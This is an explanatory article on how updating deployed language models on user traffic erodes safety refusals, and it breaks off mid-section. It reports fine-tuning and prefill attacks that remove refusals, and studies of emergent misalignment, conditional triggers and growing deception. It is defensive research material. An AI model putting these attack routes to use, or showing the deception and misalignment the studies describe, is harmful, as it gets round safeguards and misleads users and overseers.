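# Interference between tasks when language models are updated on unfiltered user traffic

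## What interference is and how models are updated on user traffic

Interference between tasks happens when a training step that improves a neural network on one task makes it worse on another. Language models are prone to it because a model uses the same set of numbers for everything it does, from debugging code to refusing a request for bomb-making instructions. A developer who changes those numbers to improve the model's code may also change what it refuses.

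The problem is most pressing for developers who keep training a released model on user traffic, meaning the conversations and reactions the model receives from users. Traffic shows what people want from a model better than any invented exercise, but it mixes very different requests. One hour of it may include tax questions, love poems, broken spreadsheets and several attempts to extract dangerous instructions. Traffic is unfiltered when the developer trains on it without removing harmful, wrong or manipulative content. For most of their history, language models have not learned this way. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) still described deployed models as "largely static" in *RL's Razor*, though some companies now update theirs within hours.

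### Training steps and training objectives

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given a text, it uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on a set of examples and low when it does well. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction opposite to the gradient, from θ to θ − ηg, where θ is the weights, g is the gradient and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many times, usually with a small batch of examples each time.

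In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defending models against harmful training data, defines the loss for one example as the sum of the negative log probabilities the model gave to each token of the answer. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, so the tokens the model found unlikely have the most effect on training. Each training step combines the gradients of all the examples in the batch, without distinguishing harmful examples from good ones.

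In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers of its own, a reward source scores them, and the training step makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compare the losses used in SFT and RL. Both average −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. In SFT the answer comes from an outside source, while in RL the model generates it and the loss multiplies the logarithm by an "advantage", the reward for that answer relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. Training on answers the current model has just produced is called on-policy training.

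Training on either objective can change all of the weights or only a few. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as restricting the model's movement to a small family of directions.

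### Measuring safety, over-refusal and forgetting

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. Guo and colleagues give the model each request in a benchmark, have a second language model judge whether each answer is unsafe, and compute ASR as the share judged unsafe. A model that refused everything would get the best possible ASR, zero, so it is also necessary to measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses.

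Forgetting is the best earlier score on a task minus the final score. If a model's best score on a set of mathematics problems was 72%, after its second update, and it scores 64% after its fifth, its forgetting is 8 points. For ASR, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss in performance measured this way. Developers can also measure how much a model has changed without scoring any answers, by using KL divergence to compare the probabilities that two versions of the model assign to the same outputs. KL divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The natural point of comparison is a reference model, a fixed and tested version against which the developer checks every later update.

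A low score does not prove that a model has lost an ability. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the early research, describes a second measure of forgetting, the time a network needs to relearn what it lost. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases of more severe loss. Refusals in language models also seem to recover quickly, though this does not help people who use a model before it is repaired. After training on 100 harmless examples had broken the refusals of two models with seven to eight billion parameters, Guo and colleagues brought ASR back to 0% with ten safety examples.

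### The gradient product

Whether one task interferes with another can be calculated for a single step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the user's task and s the gradient of a safety loss, for instance the SFT loss on a set of refusals. A step on the task moves the weights by −ηg. For a small move, the change in any loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the move, so

change in safety loss ≈ −η (g · s)

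where g · s is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with a task gradient of (3, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 2). The dot product of the gradients is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. With a step size of 0.1, a step on the task changes the safety loss by −0.1 × (−1), a rise of about 0.1. The same step lowers the task loss by about 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1, so a developer who measures only task loss sees a large improvement. The step lowers the first weight by 0.3, which adds 0.3 to the safety loss, and lowers the second by 0.1, which subtracts 0.2 from it. In a model with many weights, interference is the net effect of a great many such increases and decreases.

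Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, defined interference as a negative value of this product. They defined transfer, where practice on one example improves performance on another, as a positive value. The relation is symmetric, so in the two-weight model a step of the same size on the safety examples would raise the task loss by the same 0.1. This is one reason why safety training can make a model less useful. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) applies the product to whole tasks that language models learn one after another, where it should be about zero if the tasks share no useful information. The sign is hard to predict from how similar two examples are in subject. *Distal Interference* (2024) uses the same reasoning to show how training at one input can change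 a model's output at a distant input, unless the two gradients are perpendicular.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, measured the product on language models with a mixture of ordinary task data and harmful question-and-answer pairs. They reported it as a cosine, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients, which runs from −1 (directly opposed) to 1 (identical). The cosine was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, −0.09 when half was, and −0.16 when all of it was. The two-weight example falls in the same range, at −0.14, but two random directions among millions of weights are almost exactly perpendicular, so a steady −0.16 in a language model is much more opposition than chance would produce. Their remedy is to project the opposing part out of the task gradient before each step.

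Training on harmless traffic can damage safety even when the formula predicts no harm, because the formula describes only one small step from one point. If the reference model is at a minimum of the safety loss, s is zero, so its product with any task gradient is also zero. The safety loss can still rise as further training moves the model away from that minimum. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the case where the safety loss rises steeply in a few directions and the task gradient at first points along none of them. They proved that curvature in the task loss can still bend the path of training into those directions. The distance travelled along them grows with the square of training time, and the safety loss grows with the square of that distance. The harm therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies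 the harm by sixteen. The proof covers only early training and relies on assumptions about curvature that may not hold for a given model and task.

Guo and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety, and trained models on the 100 with the least conflict. One model, which had fulfilled none of the harmful test requests before training, fulfilled 54% of them afterward, compared with 83% after training on 100 random examples. Under a different ranking method, one of the three models fulfilled more harmful requests after training on low-conflict examples (71%) than on random ones (63%). Gradient conflict therefore affects how severe the damage is, but examples with little conflict can still cause it. A developer who screens traffic by the gradient product will catch some dangerous examples but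 should not expect to prevent the damage.

### The discovery of catastrophic interference

Interference is older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that add one to a digit until it answered all of them correctly, then taught it the 17 sums that add two. According to French, correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero after 15 rounds. People also forget when they learn competing material, but they forgot gradually in the human experiments that McCloskey and Cohen used as their model. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested several other networks on lists of items and also found that new learning quickly erased well-learned information.

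French traced the interference to the shared weights that make such networks useful. Because all knowledge is stored in one set of weights, a network can generalize to inputs it has not seen, but new learning also overwrites the old. Storing each piece of knowledge in completely separate weights would prevent both interference and generalization. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma, because a system has to be plastic enough to learn and stable enough to keep what it learned.

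Two early findings bear directly on user traffic. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on two competing lists at the same time instead of one after the other, it learned both without difficulty. French reports an experiment in which researchers first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. It then learned new items without catastrophic interference, because they resembled what it already knew. Language is also a regular domain, and language models are first trained on an enormous amount of it. One would therefore expect them to forget less abruptly than a network trained only on 17 sums. This is mostly true of their general knowledge, but they lose refusals more easily.

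### Forgetting, conflict and limited capacity

A model can lose its safety behaviour through forgetting, conflict between tasks or limited capacity. All three raise the attack success rate (ASR), and a negative inner product between task gradients can accompany any of them, so neither measurement identifies the cause. Identifying the cause matters because the remedies differ.

In forgetting, the training data contains no safety examples, so nothing in the loss preserves the model's refusals, and they weaken as it learns something unrelated. The two tasks are compatible, meaning that some setting of the weights does both well, but training has moved the weights away from it. A few safety examples should then be enough to restore refusals, which fits the finding that ten did so. Guo and colleagues needed 50 after a much longer run of 5,000 harmless examples, which also fits. General knowledge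 scores hardly changed during the repair, though one model lost almost 11 points on a test of yes-or-no questions.

Conflict means that user traffic rewards the opposite of what other training teaches. For example, a user asks for something harmful, the model supplies it, the user is delighted, and the exchange enters the training data as a success. Safety training teaches the model to refuse the same prompt. No setting of the weights can satisfy both, so adding safety examples only produces a compromise that depends on how many examples there are of each kind. Yi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into 1,000 user examples. When 5% of the user examples were harmful, the trained model gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of harmful test prompts; when 25% were harmful, it did so for 37.5%. The developer has to change the data or the reward, because more safety examples don't remove the conflict.

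Interference could also come from limited capacity, meaning that the weights have no room for every task. Federico Cassano of the coding company Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks argued in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital that a model's weights have finite capacity, and that devoting all of it to software engineering makes a better and cheaper coding model. This is a reasonable argument for a specialized product, but it isn't evidence that refusals disappear for lack of capacity. To test that, one can train a model of the same size on both tasks together. If it learns both, capacity was not the obstacle. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both of its lists when trained on them together, and a model that recovers its refusals from ten examples while keeping most of its other abilities comes close to showing the same thing. Capacity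 is a more likely cause when a small adapter has to absorb many unrelated tasks.

### What a mixed stream protects

User traffic resembles McCloskey and Cohen's simultaneous lists more than their successive ones. Coding questions, translations and recipes arrive interleaved, so each batch contains examples of the common tasks. If an update makes the model worse at translation, training on another translation example soon counteracts the damage. This protects each task in proportion to how often it appears in the traffic, so tasks that never appear get no protection.

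The gradient product shows how little protection a behaviour gets when it is rare in the traffic. Suppose that a share p of each batch exercises refusal and the rest is the user's task. The batch gradient is p·s + (1 − p)·g, and the safety loss changes by −η [p (s · s) + (1 − p)(g · s)]. In the two-weight example, s · s is 5 and g · s is −1, so the bracket comes to 6p − 1. The safety loss therefore stays constant when one example in six is a refusal. When one in a hundred is, the loss rises by 0.094 per step, compared with 0.1 when there are none. These numbers are invented, and in a real model the safety gradient grows as the safety loss rises. Even a small share of refusals may therefore eventually halt the decline, though the model may have lost much of its refusal behaviour by then.

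Most people never ask a model for anything dangerous, so refusals are rare in user traffic. Logged refusals help preserve the behaviour only if the developer trains on them, and a developer who keeps only the answers that users liked will probably discard most refusals. The same problem affects any ability that few users need, such as a minor language or an unusual file format.

### How developers update deployed models

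The most cautious way to learn from traffic is to retrain periodically on logs. The developer collects conversations over weeks or months, selects from them, trains a candidate model, and releases it if it passes testing. The delay leaves time for filtering. Each round can also start again from the reference model, so errors from one round need not carry over into the next.

Frequent online updates drop that delay to get fresher data. Cursor turns user interactions into a new checkpoint, or saved version of its coding model, every five hours. It does this partly because on-policy training needs answers from the current model, and real users can react to those answers only after the model is released. Cursor reported that releasing a checkpoint of its code-completion model and gathering the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours, which it called fast for the industry. When each version starts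 from the one before it, small losses can accumulate. An update that raised ASR by 0.1 percentage points would pass almost any test that compared it with its predecessor. About 34 five-hourly updates fit into a week. If their effects added up, ASR would rise by more than three percentage points, and only a comparison with the reference model would reveal the increase.

Per-user adapters divide the traffic by person. Li observes in *User as Engram* that most personalization still leaves the weights unchanged and keeps a user's facts in a text file or search index. When developers do write the facts into the model, the standard method is to train a separate LoRA adapter for each user. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the startup Engram imagine everyone having their own model that is always training. With separate adapters, one person's traffic cannot degrade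 the model for anyone else, and deleting an adapter restores the original model. But one user's conversations cover far fewer tasks than a million users' do, so the data contains fewer examples that help preserve the model's other skills. If that user persistently asks for harmful material, those requests also make up a large share of the data.

Researchers in continual learning, the study of how to train on a stream of changing data, have developed three kinds of methods for reducing interference. Replay trains the model on stored earlier examples together with the new ones. Regularization adds a penalty or constraint that discourages changes to what the model already does. Task-aware gating selects which parameters to use or train based on the input's task.

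## How much safety ordinary fine-tuning removes

Before choosing a protection, a developer needs to know how much safety an update would remove without one. The developer can measure this directly by training a copy of the reference model without protection on a sample of the traffic, then comparing its ASR and over-refusal rate with the original's. Published trials of this kind give an idea of what to expect, although they used tidier data than real traffic.

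### Early results on harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) is the best-known early evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat were each fine-tuned for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two similar collections of everyday instructions. GPT-4 then graded their answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers with the worst grade. Training on Alpaca raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly raised it somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1% respectively.

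Harmful data removes safety much faster than harmless data. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. With harmless data, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra passes over the data did not always do so. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others in every run on harmless data, so an average over all categories can hide a serious loss in one.

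Fine-tuning on a single task is enough to reduce safety. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), the attack success rate rose after 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and Mistral models were fine-tuned on just one task, either school mathematics, sentiment classification or code.

### Three tasks in six orders

A deployed model goes through many updates, so the safety lost in one round of training is only a first estimate of the total loss. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three rounds, one each for writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. In each round, the model made three passes over 5,000 examples of the task, none of them safety examples. They trained a new rank-16 LoRA adapter each time and merged it into the model before the next round. They tested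 all six orders of the tasks.

After every round of training, each model was tested on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, excluding its copyright questions. A classifier built for the benchmark judged the answers. Before training, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama.

| Order of tasks | Mistral ASR (%) after rounds 1, 2, 3 | Llama ASR (%) after rounds 1, 2, 3 |
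|---|---|---|
| code, summaries, questions | 59.2, 72.5, 76.2 | 30.4, 30.4, 43.3 |
| questions, summaries, code | 65.4, 72.9, 57.9 | 10.4, 22.1, 19.6 |
| summaries, code, questions | 68.3, 66.2, 74.6 | 28.7, 30.4, 52.1 |
| code, questions, summaries | 59.2, 75.0, 73.8 | 30.4, 34.6, 33.8 |
| summaries, questions, code | 68.3, 75.8, 67.1 | 28.7, 38.8, 24.6 |
| questions, code, summaries | 65.4, 62.5, 62.5 | 10.4, 22.1, 27.9 |

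Every order ended with a higher ASR than it started with. The mean rose by 16.6 percentage points to 68.7% on Mistral, and by 27.7 points to 33.5% on Llama. But Mistral already fulfilled more of the requests before training. As a share of the requests each model initially did not fulfil, the net loss was 35% for Mistral and 29% for Llama, so by this measure training hurt them about equally.

ASR depended strongly on which task came last. Llama's ASR averaged 47.7% when science questions came last, 30.9% when summaries did and 22.1% when code did. Mistral's averages had the same ranking, at 75.4%, 68.2% and 62.5%. The damage from a task also depended on what the model had learned before it. Science questions raised Llama's ASR only to 10.4% when they came first, while code raised it to 30.4% as the first task but lowered it both times it came last.

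This makes it difficult to predict the effect of a sequence of tasks from tests of single tasks. Adding up Llama's three first-round increases would predict an ASR of 57.9% after all three tasks, but the actual results ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. For Mistral, the same sum gives 88.7%, and the highest actual result was 76.2%. The sum overestimates the damage for every task order because much of the damage occurs in the first round, which on average produced 73% of Mistral's final increase and 63% of Llama's.

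With n = 240 requests, an ASR of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.2 points for Mistral's starting value. The smallest final increase in the table, 5.8 points, amounts to 14 requests and could partly be chance, but most of the others are far too large for chance to explain. Repeating the first order with three random seeds gave a mean ASR of 75.3% on Mistral and 41.0% on Llama, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.5 points. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, lost much less safety, with its ASR rising from 2.1% to a mean of 8.5% over the six orders.

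This loss can occur without interference between different tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained each model on three successive batches of code, totaling 5,000 examples, and ASR rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. A single round on 5,000 code examples had raised it by 7.1 and 24.6 points, respectively. Splitting the training into smaller updates was therefore associated with more damage on Mistral and slightly less on Llama. One run per model is too few to tell whether frequent small updates are worse than occasional large ones.

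### Why capability tests miss the loss

While safety fell, the models largely kept what they had learned. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured forgetting on the two tasks before the last one, and the mean loss was at most 2.3 points. The models also gained new skills. Mistral's score for code, which measures how closely its output matches the correct text, rose from 9.8 to 54.1.

Over-refusal also fell. On a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, Llama refused 72.4% before training and 12.3% afterward, and Mistral refused 13.0% before and 4.0% after. Users who had met needless refusals would find the model better, and a developer who judged the update by task scores and user satisfaction would probably release it.

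The comparison with forgetting is a little unfair, because the models had just trained on those tasks and had no recent training in refusal. General knowledge is a fairer comparison, since the update does not train it either. Guo and colleagues measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples, ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4% and the MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples, the MMLU score was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and any capability test would have caught a drop that large.

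The safety loss is easier to miss with LoRA adapters, the usual choice for low-compute updates. Training one on 5,000 examples raised the same model's ASR to 44.8% but lowered its MMLU score by only 3.3 points. This pattern does not hold for every model. On Qwen2.5-7B, an adapter trained on 5,000 examples raised ASR by 1.8 points and lowered MMLU by 2.6.

Adapters can also seriously damage capabilities. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained three models of about one billion parameters on 500 examples each of financial classification, science questions and arithmetic, in that order. By the end, Gemma 3 had lost an average of 19 points on the two earlier tasks and Llama 3.2 had lost 5, while Qwen 3.5 had gained 3. Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic, by 11 to 21 points. It also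 moved their output probabilities furthest from the original model's, whether arithmetic came first or last. The study did not test refusals, so we cannot tell from it whether safety fell further than capability. But its results show that a two-point loss on earlier tasks is specific to particular models and tasks, so developers should not assume it in advance.

### Refusals in the first few words

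Researchers have proposed several explanations for why refusals weaken so easily, and these lead to different predictions about which updates are dangerous. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the pretrained model it was built from, which had no safety training, to start its answers with refusal phrases reduced that model's harmfulness rate from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

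On this account, an update breaks refusals by changing how answers begin, so limiting changes to the opening should protect them. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss that penalizes changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. Ordinary training on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's ASR from 1.5% to 23.4%, while training with this loss raised it to only 3.2%. The summaries scored almost as well (50.1, against 51.7 with ordinary training). This is good evidence that the opening matters, because the experiment changed how training treated the opening but kept the task the same.

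Losing the refusal opening explains more of the lost safety in some models than in others. Guo and colleagues forced models with broken refusals to start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama-3.1 that had first trained on 10,000 additional safety examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version that had first trained on 256. They also copied the safety-trained model's final-layer activations into the broken model at the first word of the answer, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal words. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the final layer almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the preference wherever in the network the damage was.

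The account also fails to predict which models are vulnerable. Gemma-1.1-7B began 96.7% of its answers to harmful requests with "I am unable", so its refusals appear just as shallow as Llama-2's. Yet when Qi and colleagues trained it on dialogue summaries, database queries and school mathematics, its ASR rose from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. Many harmless updates will therefore leave shallow refusals intact, even though these refusals are easy to break.

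### A pull back towards pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses far more text than safety training does. They called this tendency elasticity.

Their argument treats the model as a data compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They considered a model that compresses a large pretraining dataset, a small safety dataset and a very small amount of new data. They proved that as the new data grows, compression of the two older datasets gets worse at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the safety dataset, the fit to the safety data worsens about 10,000 times as fast. The proof assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution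 and that the model compresses all three datasets together, whereas developers normally fine-tune on the new data alone.

Elasticity predicts that a model with more safety training will lose it faster when later trained on unsafe answers. To test this, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and dropped below that of the others before the decline slowed. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost safety faster. These experiments used unsafe answers that directly contradict safety training, so the loss from harmless tasks could have a different cause.

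*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 3,000 harmless Dolly examples. With randomly selected examples, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. With the examples that had the largest gradients, it reached 18.4% and 15.1%, and both models also ended closer to their pretrained versions, as predicted. The shift was small on Llama, where the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51 instead of 0.55. The model was still much closer to its safety-trained version, with a divergence of 0.14.

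The fall in over-refusal also fits elasticity, because a pretrained model does not tend to refuse anything. The effects of task order fit less well. The theorem is about dataset sizes, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 5,000 examples of every task, so it does not explain why a final round of training on code lowered Mistral's ASR from 72.9% to 57.9%.

### Safety basins with sharp edges

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, made random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open safety-trained models and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 80 harmful requests at each step. ASR stayed flat for small changes, a region they called a safety basin. Beyond a certain size of change, ASR jumped and safety failed completely almost at once. Capability was highest at the original weights and declined gradually in every direction.

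The VISAGE score measures the depth and width of a model's safety basin, the region around its weights in which it stays safe. It averages the safety margin, which is 100 minus the attack success rate (ASR), over random changes of up to half the size of the weights. On an ordinary test with 520 requests, all four models had an ASR of 2.5% or less. Their VISAGE scores varied more, with Llama-3-8B highest and Vicuna-7B lowest. A model can therefore pass a safety test while being close to the edge of its basin.

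Fine-tuning on harmless data appears to reduce safety more gradually than these random changes, which do no visible harm until one suddenly destroys the model's safety. In the six-order experiment, Llama's ASR was between 10.4% and 52.1% after every round, well away from both zero and complete failure. Guo and colleagues found that ASR climbed gradually as they trained adapters on more data. In the random-selection runs by Bach and colleagues, Qwen's VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 while its ASR rose by about ten points, so the basin shrank during training. Training also moves the weights in a chosen direction, which a basin measured with random changes may not represent. The basin could still have a sharp edge along some training paths, which tests run only at the end of each round would miss.

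It is unclear whether larger models lose safety more easily. Ji and colleagues found that safety fell faster in larger models when they were trained on unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues found that larger models had wider basins, meaning they stayed safe under larger random changes to their weights. The two experiments are too different to settle the question, and a developer can't use either to predict how quickly a very large model would lose its refusals when trained on harmless traffic.

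The basin study also shows how much an ASR depends on the test. Peng and colleagues reported 1.15% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on the AdvBench benchmark, using the model's default system prompt and counting an answer as safe if it contained a refusal phrase. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who used a trained classifier, reported 35.8% for the same model and benchmark. A published ASR is therefore a poor baseline for a developer's own update. The reference model and the updated one have to be tested on the same benchmark, with the same prompt and judge.

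### From clean tasks to user traffic

None of these experiments trained on real user traffic. Guo and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, only as an additional safety test. The six-order experiment trained on one clean task at a time. Interleaved traffic has no last task, so the large differences between orders may shrink or disappear. They could return if the traffic changes, for example when students start asking science questions in September.

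Fine-tuning on a mix of tasks can still weaken refusals. Alpaca and Dolly both contain many kinds of request, and training on them weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and several smaller models. They are probably the closest of these datasets to ordinary traffic, but unfiltered traffic also contains refusals and fulfilled harmful requests. Training on refusals lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and training on fulfilled harmful requests raises it, so the ASR measured after training on harmless data is neither an upper nor a lower bound for unfiltered traffic.

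The safety experiments were also limited to models with at most nine billion parameters, apart from OpenAI's commercial GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even among these smaller models, the damage differed widely. The same tasks raised the attack success rate by 6 points for Gemma-2-9B and 28 points for Llama-3-8B. A developer with a much larger model can use these results to decide what to measure, but has to test that model to find out how much safety it loses.

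## Deciding which conversations to train on

A developer can limit the damage from an update by leaving out some conversations. Removing those with harmful content is not enough, because training on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets weakened models' refusal of harmful requests even though the data is harmless. A developer also needs ways to find answers that are wrong, answers that pleased a user for bad reasons, and ordinary answers that are damaging to train on.

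### Harmful content and faulty answers

A content classifier is a model that reads each conversation and flags policy violations. It should catch an answer that explains how to build a bomb. It is less likely to catch code with a hidden security hole or confident but mistaken medical advice, because neither obviously violates a policy.

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

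Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than absurdly wrong advice, and it is also harder for classifiers to detect. They think the misalignment arises because a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Becoming more like a malicious character lowers the loss by making bad advice more probable, but the model also picks up the character's other habits. The researchers found a feature in GPT-4o's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) that responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

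There is little direct evidence on how often classifiers miss faulty data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) mixed harmless examples with ones that cause misalignment. OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data and a classifier based on a frontier language model both missed some of the problematic examples. But the researchers had built many of these to evade a safety monitor, so we cannot infer from this result how many a filter would miss in ordinary traffic.

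### How much bad data a mixture can hold

In real traffic, good answers far outnumber bad ones. To measure how much this helps, Wang and colleagues varied the share of faulty answers in a set of 6,000 examples. GPT-4o began giving misaligned answers when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. When trained on code, it did so only once 75% of the code was insecure. An internal feature for malicious characters had already become more active when 5% of the answers were faulty, although the model still passed the test for misaligned answers at that level.

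Honesty may suffer at lower shares of bad data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed mistaken medical answers into the Alpaca dataset and tested whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% bad data, the honesty score fell by 25% on Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% on Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate test, Llama's deception rate showed no clear increase until the share reached 30%. Qwen's rose from 18.9% to 22.8% with 2% bad data, but the percentages correspond to a test of about 180 cases, so the difference is only seven cases and could be chance.

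Dilution can also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat and asked the trained models general questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure examples, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code. Some misalignment still appeared with the same prompt at 5%.

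A second experiment used recipes in which only the fish dishes had poisonous ingredients. After training on a set in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

In user traffic, faulty answers are likely to be concentrated in tasks the model does badly. If most of them concern one programming language, a general safety test may include no prompts that trigger the behaviour the model learns from them. The developer should test the updated model on prompts that resemble the traffic, including the parts most likely to contain errors.

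Later training on good data may also leave misbehavior that the general test misses. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the measured misalignment from a model trained on insecure code by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat and found that models could pass the general test but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure code. The secure code may have worked better because it came from the same task, but Wang and colleagues did not report testing their model on prompts that resembled the insecure code. Researchers have tested protections such as replay when 10 to 30% of the training data was harmful, but they did not identify a smaller share that is reliably safe in these experiments.

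### Selecting answers that users liked

A developer can filter conversations by user reactions, which are free to collect, but keeping the highest-rated conversations removes the worst answers only if users dislike them. Someone who wants reassurance may prefer a comforting falsehood, and a malicious user may deliberately reward harmful behaviour.

Hu and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with language models playing the users of an AI therapist. Some users were "biased", meaning they wanted support for harmful choices such as returning to heavy drinking. Each user rated the conversation, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 10,000 highest-rated of about 20,000 conversations. The trained model's deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, 28.8% when 20% were and 36.5% when all were.

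With about 180 test cases, each rate has a standard error of more than three percentage points. The increase with 10% biased users could therefore easily be due to chance, although the results are consistent with a gradual rise. Real users might also behave differently. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that ratings can replace checking the answers, but it does not show how much harm a small group of users would do.

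### Selecting examples by gradient size

Some damaging examples look normal. Bach and colleagues searched for these by measuring the norm, or length, of each example's gradient. The norm is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries, so the task gradient (3, 1) in the two-weight model has a norm of √10, or about 3.2. An example whose gradient has a large norm would change the model a lot. Unlike the gradient product, the norm can be computed without safety examples, but it doesn't show whether the change would help or harm safety.

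The selection algorithm works on one batch at a time:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Discard examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch mean. This leaves about 68% of them.
3. Compute the gradient length of each remaining example and find the median.
4. Train on the examples closest to the median, up to a fixed share of the original batch, normally 20%.

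The loss filter removes examples with very low loss, which the model has already learned, and outliers with very high loss. It also avoids computing their gradients. The following batch of five examples, with invented numbers, shows the procedure.

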